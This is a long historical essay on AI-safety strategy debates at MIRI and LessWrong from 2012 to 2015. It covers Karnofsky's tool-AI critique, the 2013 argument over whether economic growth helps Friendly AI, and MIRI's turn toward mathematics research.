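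Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and shows the user the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. He contrasted this with an agent, which works out the best action and carries it out. He thought a very intelligent program could also work as a tool. People could inspect its reasoning, test its suggestions, and perhaps even use it to solve the problem of Friendly AI. He added that nearly all existing software worked as tools, so the institute was in effect promoting a more dangerous approach than the normal one.

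Only Karnofsky's second objection bears on whether the institute's work would do good or harm. He said that the first showed at most that a theory of Friendly AI could reduce risk by a limited amount, which would still be an improvement. His argument for harm also requires that tool AI be possible and much safer than agent AI, and that the institute be drawing people towards agents. His third objection, that the future would probably make the idea of Friendly AI irrelevant, supports his view that the institute would have no effect.

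Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not answered in its published writing. He put the point about tools in the second group. He and Yudkowsky later replied that tools have safety problems of their own, and that studying tools and other approaches was part of a Friendly AI researcher's job. If the institute was doing this, Karnofsky had less reason to fear that it was steering people towards agents. But some readers felt that Yudkowsky had missed the point that the institute should investigate tools and promote them if they proved safer.

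Karnofsky also thought that withholding money from the institute would probably help its mission more than donating, partly because it would encourage the institute to improve. He suggested that people who cared about existential risk could save their money for other groups in the future.

### Going in circles

Muehlhauser defended strategic research in a LessWrong post in June 2012. He wrote that it is often hard to tell whether an analysis will be useful, but that the alternative is "to act blindly". He also thought FHI probably had the advantage over the institute in this kind of research. The institute could therefore consider strategy very important and still leave much of it to Oxford.

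Later that year Dai asked why neither the institute nor LessWrong had produced any good strategists. Someone close to the institute had told him that its staff had written a lot but nothing in publishable form, and that many felt the work was going in circles. The arguments on LessWrong seemed no better to him.

Muehlhauser agreed that strategy work was "bogged down" at the time. Salamon had left to set up an organisation that taught rationality, Shulman was on leave, and he had put his own series aside. He expected things to improve with a planned wiki on AI risk and a book on superintelligence that Bostrom was writing.

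Dai thought the problem was deeper than a shortage of staff. People had collected many considerations but had no common scale for weighing them, so they had to rely on intuition, which he thought especially unreliable here. Muehlhauser could imagine putting them all into one large probability tree, but he worried that so many made-up numbers wouldn't be much use. In the emulation question, for example, anyone can write down the calculation, but the answer depends on the probabilities they choose.

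Muehlhauser hoped to avoid this by recommending work that already looked useful and would also yield information, such as how hard Friendly AI is. This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but it assumes that the work is unlikely to do serious harm while people are learning. Dai had already questioned that assumption about decision theory.

Dai also suggested that the institute try harder to recruit strategists, not just mathematicians. Muehlhauser replied that a mathematician could show some ability fairly quickly by commenting on a well-defined problem, whereas a would-be strategist needed to read 500 pages and spend months talking to the staff before anyone could judge their ability. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) contains similar reasoning about talent, and dates from the year MIRI chose to concentrate on mathematics.

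### How far the term spread

People on LessWrong looked for crucial considerations much more often than they used the phrase. The phrase reached them from Oxford in 2011, when the Future of Humanity Institute held a contest for philosophy students to propose a thesis on a crucial consideration for humanity's future. *Competition* (2011), a notice on a Portuguese-language philosophy blog, dates the contest to that November and gives the prize as £2,000. A LessWrong member posted the announcement on the forum, where it received two comments.

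In June 2017 the LessWrong member ignoranceprior wrote the forum's own page on the subject, *Crucial Considerations*, which defined the term in one sentence and credited Bostrom in another. A copy from late 2025 lists only six posts, including the announcement of the prize and a post linking to Bostrom's 2014 talk. The EA Forum has a fuller entry.

The six posts are a poor measure of how often people thought this way, because members add posts to the page by hand. Nobody had added Dai's post or Muehlhauser's series, although both are about considerations that could overturn a plan. The wording of Muehlhauser's list is better evidence about the use of the term. He used two of Bostrom's other terms in it, "differential technological development" and "information hazards", but didn't call any of his 25 questions a crucial consideration.

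By 2012 the institute and FHI were almost certainly working together. Muehlhauser reported thousands of hours of discussion between their researchers, and Shulman had recently spent two weeks in Oxford working on strategy with FHI staff almost every day. Little of this appeared in public at the time. Muehlhauser expected much of it to end up in Bostrom's book, so the institute was contributing to the Oxford work as well as drawing on it.

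## Is economic growth good or bad for AI safety? The debate of 2013

Most of the strategy discussion of 2012 took place in private, but in June 2013 Yudkowsky publicly asked on LessWrong whether faster economic growth is good or bad for AI safety. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he compared a world whose economy grows by 1 percent a year with one that grows by 4 percent, and asked which is more likely to build a Friendly AI before an unfriendly one. He thought the slower one probably was.

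Yudkowsky didn't welcome this conclusion. He had grown up believing that growth explains much of the difference between modern life and the Middle Ages, and he still thought it would be good if humanity could expect steady technological progress. Some effective altruists were trying to increase growth directly, a goal almost everyone approves of. If Yudkowsky was right, they were making the outcome he feared most a little more likely.

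### More time for the harder problem

Yudkowsky's argument begins with the premise that the long-run future depends on a race between Friendly and unfriendly AI. He thought humanity would most likely lose because a Friendly AI requires a strong theory of how a machine can keep improving itself without losing its goals. Developing that theory takes what he called serial depth, meaning that each insight builds on earlier ones and has to wait for them.

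People who build an unfriendly AI can do without the theory. They can combine many pieces that different teams work on at the same time, and use computing power to make up for what they don't understand. A richer world has more researchers and computers. These help both kinds of project, but Yudkowsky expected them to help the unfriendly kind more.

Suppose the theory needs 30 steps in sequence and each takes a year, however many people work on it. Unfriendly AI needs 3,000 person-years of work that can be divided freely among researchers. With 100 researchers, the unfriendly project takes 30 years, so both finish at the same time. If growth doubles the number of researchers in both fields, the unfriendly project takes 15 years, when the theory is only half finished. With 50 researchers, it takes 60 years and finishes 30 years after the theory. The real contrast is surely less extreme, but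 the argument only requires that extra people and computers speed up the theory less than they speed up unfriendly AI.

Yudkowsky answered several objections in advance. Growth gives altruists more money for Friendly AI, but also more to the rest of the field. It may speed up the technology for enhancing human intelligence, but it speeds up unfriendly AI too. It may produce more geniuses, but some of them will work on unfriendly AI. In each case, he thought, people were counting one benefit of growth without accounting for the earlier arrival of unfriendly AI. He would rather live in a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 than in 2035.

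### What he was not proposing

Yudkowsky wanted to know whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to help growth when they come along. He did not propose that anyone try to slow the world economy. He expected such an attempt to have very little effect, and thought many ways of trying would be risky.

He had small opportunities of this kind himself. He had thought of publishing some ideas for raising a country's growth, such as a network of self-driving electric cars. His writing was extremely unlikely to lead anyone to adopt them, but he was still reluctant to attempt something that would leave everyone worse off if it succeeded. His reluctance was a modest form of the general policy of being slow to act while it is unknown whether an action would do good or harm.

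Anyone can invent a remote story in which an action backfires, and Yudkowsky called such stories "cheap and meaningless". He took the worry about growth more seriously because the harm followed from what he considered the most likely course of events. This distinction is useful, since taking every such story seriously would rule out any action. But people still have to judge which stories are remote, and they may be too quick to dismiss those in which their own projects do harm. Yudkowsky's example of a meaningless story was MIRI achieving the opposite of its purpose, although Karnofsky had argued for something close to that a year earlier.

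Yudkowsky was more confident about computer hardware than about growth in general. When a commenter asked about a world where chips improved by only 4 or 5 percent a year, like the economy, he thought such a world would have a much higher chance of survival. AI builders would have to rely on better algorithms, and people would be more likely to enhance human intelligence before anyone built an AI.

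Growth combines many changes, and some of them work against each other. A commenter, Kawoomba, pointed out that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost any other effect could outweigh the overall growth rate. A new cold war between America and China, for example, would reduce growth but speed up research on technologies with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed with the general point. Another commenter, roystgnr, concluded that the question wasn't well defined until somebody said what was causing the growth. That seems right, and it matters when deciding whether to support a policy, because two policies that add the same amount to national income could have opposite effects on AI.

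### Christiano's five premises

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote the most detailed criticism in the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* He listed five claims he thought the argument needed. He didn't see how anyone could defend a probability above one half for any of them, and he put the chance that all five were true below 1 percent. Yudkowsky replied with his own odds for some of them.

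| Claim, as Christiano listed it | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whether people get Friendly or unfriendly AI matters most for future welfare | At most 1/2 | 5:1 to 10:1 in favour |
| 2. This will happen quite soon, and relevant AI work has begun | At most 1/2 | Not relevant to the argument |
| 3. The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals | At most 1/2 | 2:1 to 4:1 in favour, for claims 3 and 4 together |
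| 4. The main extra difficulty of that theory is its serial depth | At most 1/2 | Included with claim 3 |
| 5. A 1 percent boost to this year's economy has a non-negligible effect on how far AI work runs in parallel | At most 1/2 | 10:1 or better, but not a separate claim |

If five independent claims each have a probability of one half, the chance that all of them are true is about 3 percent. To get below 1 percent, Christiano must have thought some of the claims were considerably less likely than one half. At exactly 1 percent, the typical claim would have a probability of about 40 percent.

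Christiano then guessed that if the whole story were true, one year of 1 percent higher productivity would make the future about 0.002 percent worse. Since he gave the story at most a 1 percent chance, the expected loss was about 0.00002 percent. He thought other effects of growth would far outweigh this loss, and that the benefit from a lower risk of war alone would be several orders of magnitude larger.

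He also questioned whether having more people in a field makes disaster more likely. If a dam's safety depends on understanding it before building it, it would be odd to conclude that hiring more people makes the dam more dangerous because one of them may stumble on a careless way to build it. But the comparison is imperfect, because a single unfriendly superintelligence might stop anyone else from building a safe one, while a careless dam builder doesn't stop careful ones from finishing their own dams.

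### The unpacking dispute

Yudkowsky objected to the form of Christiano's argument as well as its numbers. He described an "unpacking fallacy", in which a critic makes an event look improbable by breaking one route to it into a long list of requirements. Someone could have done this to the moon landing before it happened, but some of the requirements would have proved unnecessary, and the list would have left out other ways of getting there. People also tend to forget that if the early steps succeed, the theory behind them is probably sound, which makes the later steps more likely.

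He thought Christiano's list was wrong to make the argument depend on AI arriving soon, because even 80 years might not be enough for the theory. He also thought the third and fourth claims were really one, that Friendly AI involves problems of insight that people can't easily divide among themselves. And he thought the fifth claim was hardly separate from the first, because if AI determines the long-run future, today's growth can only matter greatly through its effect on AI.

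Multiplying Yudkowsky's odds gives a rough idea of how far apart he and Christiano were, though Yudkowsky did not multiply them himself and rejected treating the premises as separate. Odds of 5:1 are a probability of 0.83, and odds of 10:1 are 0.91. At the low end, 0.83 × 0.67 × 0.91 is about 0.5, and at the high end, 0.91 × 0.80 × 0.91 is about 0.66. Christiano's figure was under 0.01, so their estimates for the same argument differed by a factor of at least fifty.

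Neither figure was based on measurement or experiment. Much of the difference came from how each man divided up the argument and which parts he thought were obvious. A reader who accepted Yudkowsky's list would think the argument probably true, while one who accepted Christiano's would give it little further thought. A conclusion about whether growth is good or bad deserves little confidence when it is derived this way, though some answers are still better than others.

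Agreement about the probability wouldn't have settled whether growth was good or bad overall. Combining Christiano's 0.002 percent with a probability of 0.5 to 0.66 gives an expected loss from growth of 0.001 to 0.0013 percent. If the benefit from less war is a thousand times his original figure, or 0.02 percent, growth is still good overall by a wide margin. To reach the opposite conclusion, Yudkowsky needed the loss to be larger than Christiano guessed, or the other benefits of growth to matter much less for the long-run future. He argued for the second. He valued peace and prosperity on one planet, but thought they mattered on the largest scale only if they changed which kind of AI people built.

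Christiano denied that unpacking was a fallacy here. He accepted that someone can make a past event look improbable by listing its requirements, but he thought most such events really had been improbable beforehand, just as any particular set of lottery numbers is very unlikely to win even though some set does. He also argued that the alternative to Yudkowsky's story was all the other ways the future might go, not a single rival story with its own long list of requirements. He added that he knew of nobody with a good record of prediction who reasoned as Yudkowsky did.

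Muehlhauser pointed the two of them to psychological research on how people's estimates change when a question spells out its parts. Chris Hallquist, who read some of it for him, described an experiment by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler. People gave a higher probability to a death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to a death from "natural causes", although the two mean the same thing. The experiment bears only indirectly on the dispute, because it concerns lists of alternatives and Yudkowsky was complaining about lists of requirements. Nick Beckstead, another commenter, noted that the experiments show that people give inconsistent answers to the same question, but not which way of asking it gives the better answer. People might be making a mistake when they fail to unpack a claim.

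### What does not speed up with the economy

Christiano argued for growth on the grounds that it mostly speeds up what people are trying to do. Science, education, government and charity all move faster. Natural disasters and ageing don't speed up, and wars and accidents speed up less than the economy does. A faster-growing world therefore reaches any given level of technology after fewer wars and disasters. Its people also get more education in a lifetime, because education becomes more efficient and they don't age faster. If people are generally trying to do good things, he concluded, the overall effect should be good.

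Yudkowsky asked how this would help in the situation he feared most, a "local FOOM", in which one AI project rapidly improves itself and overtakes the rest of the world. Christiano gave it a small probability but thought growth would help even then. Better education and public discussion might lead someone to delay switching on an AI, or make researchers more likely to listen to correct arguments about which approach was safer. A government that was not at war would be under less pressure to take risks.

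He was uncomfortable giving such specific examples, because he didn't think anyone could foresee the situation that would decide the value of the whole future. Yudkowsky wanted concrete examples so that their weak points would show. He replied that people who reach the same decision sooner have had less time to think about it. He also restated the question: if the economic progress from 1913 to 2013 had taken ten fewer years, so that the world had the same wealth by 2003, would its chances with AI be better or worse? He was not asking whether a poor world is wiser than a rich one.

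Put this way, the question is which things don't speed up when the economy does. Christiano had named harmful ones, such as natural disasters, and if the main ones are harmful, saving ten years is good. Wei Dai thought that some of the main ones were helpful.

Dai offered an example with made-up numbers. Unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000. Each year, people do 10 units of work on unfriendly AI and one unit on Friendly AI. Unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years if the economy doesn't grow, and in about 35 years if the work in both fields grows by 5 percent a year.

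In both cases, Friendly AI researchers have done only about 100 of their 2,000 units when time runs out. Growth at the same rate in both fields doesn't change who wins the race, but Dai worried that it leaves fewer years for something else to change the balance between them. If such a change has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the chance that it comes in time is about 63 percent over 100 years but only about 30 percent over 35. To make up for this, growth would have to raise the yearly chance to almost 3 percent, which Dai thought unlikely.

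Yudkowsky suggested that the change might come from the rationalist and effective altruist movements, which were growing faster than the economy. A commenter called owencb considered this the strongest single argument that economic growth might currently be bad. But he pointed out that the argument fails if faster economic growth speeds up the movements' growth in the same proportion. He guessed that it speeds up their growth by less, but he didn't know how anyone could measure this.

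Other commenters doubted that growth would help the two kinds of research equally. Owencb thought that richer societies usually spend a larger share of their money on things with no quick return, such as AI safety, whereas AI itself makes money and attracts funding anyway. Jimrandomh argued that chip research already had as much money as it could use, so extra money would do more for Friendly AI, which had very little. He admitted that he wanted growth to turn out to be good.

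The other side may have been biased too. The commenter Vaniver suspected that people see their own work as a chain of difficult steps but think a larger team could speed up other people's work. Yudkowsky had spent years on the theory of Friendly AI, so he knew its difficulties more directly than those his competitors faced.

### Grace's objection

Katja Grace, who later ran the forecasting project AI Impacts, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions for the sake of argument but thought his conclusion still didn't follow. She wrote that growth should make research less parallel. If the economy grows much faster than the population, each person gets more done in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence what would otherwise have taken several people, working at the same time or one after another.

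Suppose a theory needs 60 units of work, done in sequence, and a researcher does one unit a year for 30 years. The first researcher retires halfway through, and the second has to learn what the first knew before continuing. If growth doubles each researcher's yearly output, the first can finish the theory alone. Unfriendly AI may also arrive twice as soon, but the theory advances twice as fast too, and nobody loses time relearning the first half. On this view, growth is more like slowing the clock than speeding it up, because everyone can do more before the deadline.

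The objection depends on whether growth speeds up thinking. Grace mentioned self-driving cars and better coffee lids, which free researchers from small chores. Somebody who works eight hours a day and gains an hour by not driving can do about 12 percent more work. This doesn't help much if faster computers have meanwhile halved the time needed to build an unfriendly AI. Grace recognised that growth might speed up other activities without speeding up thinking and preparation, but she thought this was far from obvious and would need its own argument.

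Yudkowsky also assumed that a wealthier planet would have more AI researchers. Grace saw no clear reason why higher productivity should change their number much. Evidence about research fields in growing economies could help settle this disagreement, but it wouldn't show how many consecutive steps a theory of Friendly AI requires, because nobody has completed one.

### Who changed their minds

Dai had assumed, without much thought, that slower growth was better for Friendly AI. After reading the discussions on LessWrong and Facebook, he wrote that he should perhaps be less certain. Yudkowsky said the debate had made him question the conclusion too, but he didn't reject it.

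Carl Shulman contributed through the Facebook discussion. Yudkowsky linked to Shulman's opinion at the end of his post, and Muehlhauser copied Shulman's comments to LessWrong. Muehlhauser also wished that Yudkowsky and Christiano could work through their disagreement at length with Shulman as moderator, which suggests that he trusted Shulman to be fair to both.

Christiano did not move towards Yudkowsky's view, but he said the exchange had given him a more precise idea of what Yudkowsky thought likely. Two of the people most inclined to think growth was harmful ended up less sure, and nobody in the main exchange switched sides. In 2014 Bostrom also thought it very hard to tell whether growth was good or bad.

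Dai also disagreed with Yudkowsky on a related point. He thought the hardest part of Friendly AI was giving a machine the right values, a problem he considered more philosophical than technical. Humanity had plenty of technical talent to recruit later, but much less untapped philosophical talent. If he was right, extra wealth would help less with the hardest part, because there would be few suitable people to hire.

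### Models of growth and risk

Economists later modeled part of this debate mathematically. Leopold Aschenbrenner published a model of growth and existential risk in 2020, and he and Philip Trammell developed it further in 2024. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given period if none has happened yet. In the model, better technology lets people consume more but can raise the hazard rate. Society can lower the rate by giving up some consumption for safety.

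In the model, faster progress may reduce the total risk for two reasons, even if it raises the hazard rate for a while. First, society spends less time at each level of technology, including the dangerous ones. Second, richer people are willing to give up more for safety, because an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and they have a better future to protect. If society chooses its safety policy well, the hazard rate can rise at first and then fall as technology advances, so faster growth brings the safer period forward.

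Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous stage of technology carries a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 18 percent if the stage lasts 100 years, but about 9.5 percent if faster growth shortens it to 50.

AI may not fit this pattern, because much of the danger could come from a single event, the creation of the first superintelligence. Suppose this event follows the dangerous stage and carries a 20 percent risk of its own after 100 years of preparation. If the risk would also be 20 percent after only 50 years, faster growth is still safer. But if it would be above about 28 percent, the extra danger from AI outweighs the benefit of a shorter dangerous stage, and slower growth is safer.

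Aschenbrenner and Trammell allow for such exceptions. In their model, acceleration can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself adds enough danger. Yudkowsky argued that speed does add danger, because the theory needed for safety can't keep up. The model doesn't refute his argument, since it covers technological progress in general and doesn't include a race between Friendly and unfriendly AI research. It also doesn't estimate how many steps in Friendly AI research must be done in sequence, or how much extra computing power helps unfriendly AI research.

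One reader of the 2020 version raised a related difficulty by imagining that growth stopped for a thousand years. As the reader understood the model, the yearly risk would then stay constant and the total would keep rising. The reader instead expected the yearly risk to fall almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. If the danger comes only from making each discovery, faster growth brings the same discoveries sooner and does not change the total risk.

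The same reader noticed that the graphs covered hundreds of years, whereas people worried about AI usually think about the next 20 to 100. Over the first century, the scenario with faster growth appeared to have the higher risk. Someone who expects the decisive event within decades therefore has little reason to be reassured by a hazard rate that falls later. Another commenter agreed with Shulman's criticisms of the research and thought people were changing their minds too much because of a simple model.

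The model's more optimistic results also depend on society spending more on safety as it gets richer. At an October 2025 seminar, Hoover Institution's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Stanford economist Chad Jones asked whether people are massively underinvesting in reducing AI's potential harms, including existential risk. If they are, and they continue to as they get richer, faster growth may still shorten the dangerous period, but it won't bring the extra safety spending that is supposed to end it.

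## MIRI chooses mathematics over strategy research, 2013 to 2015

Early in 2013 the Singularity Institute, newly renamed MIRI, spent dozens of hours deciding what to do next and consulted more than twenty outsiders. That April it announced in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) that it would put much less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Strategy research would get a minority of the research budget.

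A new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), had already taken over MIRI's rationality training, and Singularity University had acquired the Singularity Summit. The planners probably also favoured the transition from the start. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters that it had been a goal for roughly a decade.

### Three kinds of research

MIRI divided its research into three kinds. Expository research explains existing work that nobody has written up clearly, such as arguments found only in conversation or old mailing lists. Strategic research studies how technologies will develop and which actions available today would help most. Friendly AI research aims to solve the technical problems of building a Friendly AI.

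MIRI cited Bostrom's 2007 chapter, which introduced the term "crucial consideration", to support the claim that strategic research can improve humanity's chances. MIRI didn't use the term, but its leaders knew the chapter and agreed with its general point when they decided to spend most of their money on mathematics instead.

MIRI also divided Friendly AI research into mathematics problems, which researchers could already state clearly, and philosophy problems, which they could not yet. One philosophy problem was how to work out what humans really value. One mathematics problem was the Löbian obstacle, named after the logician Martin Löb. Suppose an AI rewrites itself only when it can prove that the new version will act well. The new version will rely on proofs too, so the AI must prove that whatever the new version proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of logic cannot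 prove this in general about itself. The AI can therefore approve only successors that use a weaker logic, and the logic gets weaker with each rewrite, unless researchers find a way around the theorem. MIRI hoped that the philosophy problems would turn into mathematics problems over time, as questions about information and rational choice had in the twentieth century.

### The reasons for the choice

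MIRI still believed that more strategy research would be very valuable if done well. Shulman was due to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and Yudkowsky had spent most of January to March on the economics of an intelligence explosion. MIRI gave three reasons for not doing more.

It was hard to hire people to do good strategic research. Very few had the knowledge and ability, and newcomers struggled to catch up because most of the existing analysis was unwritten. MIRI also thought it had an advantage in Friendly AI research, since Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the theory. Academics took up mathematics more readily than strategy because a mathematician can work on a clear problem without caring why MIRI wants it solved, while a strategic argument usually depends on several assumptions about AI that other researchers may reject. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, commented on a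 draft of one MIRI result within hours of it appearing online.

Mathematical research was also cheap to try. MIRI ran its first workshop in November 2012 with four participants, who produced a new probabilistic logic. MIRI expected later workshops to cost about $5,000 each and planned to learn from them before hiring anyone.

These reasons show that MIRI could produce mathematics more easily than strategy research and that more people would notice it, but they don't show whether the work would do good or harm. Someone who thought the mathematics might help build unfriendly AI would see academics' attention as a drawback.

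MIRI also expected other groups to cover what it was giving up. FHI and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge could do outreach with the prestige of their universities, and Bostrom was writing his book on superintelligence. Dividing the work this way can be consistent with a policy of studying the large questions first, provided that organisations doing other work are willing to stop if those studying the questions find a reason to.

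Muehlhauser's reasons differed slightly from Yudkowsky's. In *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Open Philanthropy's record of an October 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't dealing with Friendly AI and probably wouldn't, so MIRI had to. He had little hope of handing finished results to a careless project thirty years later, because he thought builders had to design for safety from the beginning. Muehlhauser partly agreed, but he also expected the technical work to improve strategy. He thought some strategic questions could only be answered by trying to build such systems. Technical problems also attracted extremely able people, some of whom might later think about strategy.

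Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, doubted at the same meeting that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also thought more technical work might let researchers add safety to a design later. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked why an AI would be dangerous just because it contained parts, such as a vision system, whose inner workings nobody understood. Yudkowsky said he would accept many such parts in a Friendly AI, provided they didn't control how it modified itself. If Steinhardt and Amodei were right, MIRI might have been right to choose technical research but picked the wrong problems.

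### The positive case

Two months after announcing the change, Muehlhauser argued in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that the technical work might be among the best ways to do good. He started from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis. Beckstead had argued that what matters most, in expectation, is the path along which humanity develops over millions, billions and trillions of years. One way to improve that path is to prevent extinction. Another, which might be easier, is to make a lasting change in values or social norms.

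Beckstead suggested a way of turning this into an argument for Friendly AI research, without necessarily endorsing it:

1. To a first approximation, only the future of humanity matters.
2. That future is far more sensitive to how machine intelligence develops than to anything else.
3. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence develop in a better way.
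4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do this.
5. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of Friendly AI research.

Muehlhauser compared humanity to people launching a probe towards distant stars that will soon be out of reach forever. They can affect those stars only by affecting what is inside the probe. If superintelligence is like the probe, its goals will override most of what people achieve by other means. People who are uncertain about strategy may not be able to predict how an ordinary good deed will affect the next billion years, but they can at least work on the superintelligence's goals.

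However, the second step also makes mistakes matter more. If the future is extremely sensitive to how machine intelligence develops, a project that makes that development go slightly worse does enormous harm. The third step concerns only projects known to help, so the argument needs the fourth step to show both that Friendly AI research helps and that it is the best option.

Muehlhauser called the fourth step the most dubious and the least explored. He listed possible alternatives to Friendly AI research, including strategy research, better technological forecasting and the spread of effective altruism, and said he intended the post as a sketch to start discussion. So MIRI had already shifted most of its research effort on the basis of a claim that its director considered weakly supported. Because he had other reasons for the shift, such as the strategic lessons he hoped to learn, he could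 support it without being confident that Friendly AI research was the best option, as long as he thought it was unlikely to do much harm.

He was also less sure than Yudkowsky that MIRI should ever build a Friendly AI itself, and they compromised on a mission statement under which MIRI would do so only "as necessary".

### Can people safely investigate?

Before the institute changed its name, Dai had raised a problem with this kind of learning by doing. If the best current estimate is that trying to build a Friendly AI increases the risk, a defender of the project can answer that the estimate may be wrong, so a team should investigate seriously before anyone gives up. Dai understood this to be a common view at the institute, and Shulman made a version of the argument to him.

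Wei Dai's only objection to the answer, in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, was that the investigation itself could be dangerous if the people doing it were not fully rational. They might overestimate their abilities, refuse to abandon a theory after years of work on it, or come to enjoy their status as Friendly AI researchers. Even if most of them decided to give up, a few could leave to start their own AI project and take the dangerous knowledge with them.

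This complicates the advice to study first and act later. Studying how to build a powerful machine is risky because it produces some of the knowledge needed to build one. Studying which goals to pursue carries less of this risk.

Readers proposed several precautions. One mentioned a NASA software group whose testers had a semi-antagonistic relationship with its programmers, and others suggested a separate team to judge feasibility, or two teams that worked independently and compared conclusions. Dai liked how cryptographers choose standard methods, by having dozens of teams attack one another's designs, but he didn't expect a Friendly AI project to have enough people or money for that.

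Muehlhauser joined the discussion in September 2013. He pointed out that MIRI was still years away from recruiting a team to build anything, and asked whether the question mattered for policy yet. Dai thought it did. He argued that every reasonable precaution would at least double the resources the project needed, and would slow it down compared with projects run by people who didn't care about safety. He thought this made Friendly AI even harder than it had looked, and strengthened his earlier argument that work on it might do more harm than good.

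Muehlhauser had always assumed that the task was extremely hard. He doubted that a nonprofit would finish a Friendly AI first, or even speed up AI by much. He wanted humanity to have more safety research available when AI became imminent. He asked whether Dai wouldn't prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it to one with 40.

Dai wasn't sure he would. He shared the worry, already raised on LessWrong, that an almost friendly machine might be worse than one that doesn't care about people at all. Muehlhauser said an earlier discussion had persuaded him of this danger. He thought the key questions were how much an attempt at Friendly AI would increase the chance of such a machine, and how much of an increase people should accept. He expected to learn more about the first question from technical work than from any other research. But when Dai asked what strategic information the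 workshops had produced so far, Muehlhauser said very little, because MIRI hadn't been running them for long.

### An open community or a few experts

Dai couldn't understand why MIRI was making a big push to popularise Friendly AI research, which he thought probably harmful or at best highly uncertain, while making almost no effort to interest people in strategy. Muehlhauser objected to "almost no efforts", saying that most of MIRI's publications were about strategy, that he interviewed experts about it for MIRI's blog, and that MIRI had paid Shulman's salary for years. Dai admitted that he had paid more attention to LessWrong than to the blog and had underestimated MIRI's strategy work. He asked why Muehlhauser didn't also post it on LessWrong, where one piece had received eleven comments after getting none on the blog.

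A larger disagreement concerned strategic knowledge that only a few people held. Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had already considered most of Dai's strategic ideas. At MIRI's strategy meetings, people very quickly reached arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for five years or more but that Muehlhauser had never seen written down. Dai asked whether he was the only one who found this crazy. He thought humanity was unlikely to get a good outcome if only two or three people had thought deeply about how to reach one, and he wanted a community of talented people to study and debate the question openly.

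Muehlhauser shared the frustration. He said that higher pay wouldn't make the two men write faster, and that having someone interview them and write up the notes had mostly failed unless he did it himself. Both men had also spent the time on other valuable work. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, for example, was by then the most common answer when Muehlhauser asked useful newcomers how they had found MIRI.

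Dai thought this confused adding to what Yudkowsky and Shulman already knew with adding to what the public knew. It might be hard to find somebody who could do the first, but the second was much easier. In his view, new strategists only had to catch up with the published work, and MIRI discouraged them by suggesting otherwise. He also argued that private analysis wasn't a very good guide even for MIRI, because nobody outside could check it.

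This last argument seems the strongest, given what both men believed about the subject. Nobody could run an experiment to find the right strategy, so criticism was one of the few ways to discover a missing consideration. Rediscovering an old argument in public may teach the experts nothing, but it lets other people find the mistake in it. Still, the experts could tell a newcomer which objections had already failed, and without their help an open debate might repeat the same errors for years.

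Dai also worried that MIRI could not easily reverse its choice. Its papers would attract people who enjoyed the problems for their own sake, and those people would publish more papers and attract others. He asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that the work was dangerous. MIRI began withholding research in 2018, but it could do nothing about work that was already public.

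Muehlhauser's hopes for recruitment make this worry harder to dismiss. He told Dai that a nonprofit would probably not speed up AI very much, but he expected mathematics to bring some of the world's most able people into the field. If MIRI could attract enough of them to improve strategy, they could also be enough to advance AI. His best reply was that MIRI was concentrating on research it considered safe to publish. Dai doubted that anyone could reliably judge in advance which research was safe.

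Muehlhauser passed on Yudkowsky's suggestion that the three of them discuss the matter in person a few days later. Dai agreed, but warned that he argued better in writing and that Yudkowsky had the advantage in conversation. Another reader asked them to publish a summary. Muehlhauser also posted some rough thoughts on enhancing human intelligence, to see whether lowering his standards would produce strategy writing more quickly. He reported that the experiment seemed to have failed, although one reader had found the post useful.

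### What a year of strategy work produced

MIRI produced more strategic and expository work in 2013 than its announced priorities might suggest. *2013 in Review Strategic and Expository Research* (2014) lists twelve papers and book chapters, 23 analytical blog posts and 16 interviews with experts, though the chapters were written in earlier years. MIRI's staff also gave Bostrom more than 100 hours of feedback on drafts of his book.

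Muehlhauser concluded that this work had changed MIRI's views only slightly. Strong tests of its assumptions that were also easy to run were hard to find. He thought that researchers had already found most of the easy insights about superintelligence over the previous 15 years, and that it might take ten doctoral theses to get a "2:1 Bayesian update" about one important variable. Such an update doubles the odds of a claim, which would raise a 50 percent probability to 67 percent.

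Doubling the odds can be enough to change a plan, even if it sounds like a poor return on twenty theses. In the earlier example of an invented charity, project A had a 10 percent chance of going badly. If the odds of that double, the chance rises to about 18 percent, and project B becomes the better choice. If they double again, the chance is about 31 percent, and project A does harm on average. The twenty theses would therefore be well worth having for someone about to spend a fortune on A, but worth much less to someone whose decision was nowhere near changing.

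Muehlhauser's estimate also concerns evidence, but people may be able to find a missing argument without new evidence. Most steps on Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder came from thinking harder about facts people already had. Muehlhauser believed that most of the easy arguments were known too, but the outsiders who might have tested this belief couldn't read many of those arguments.

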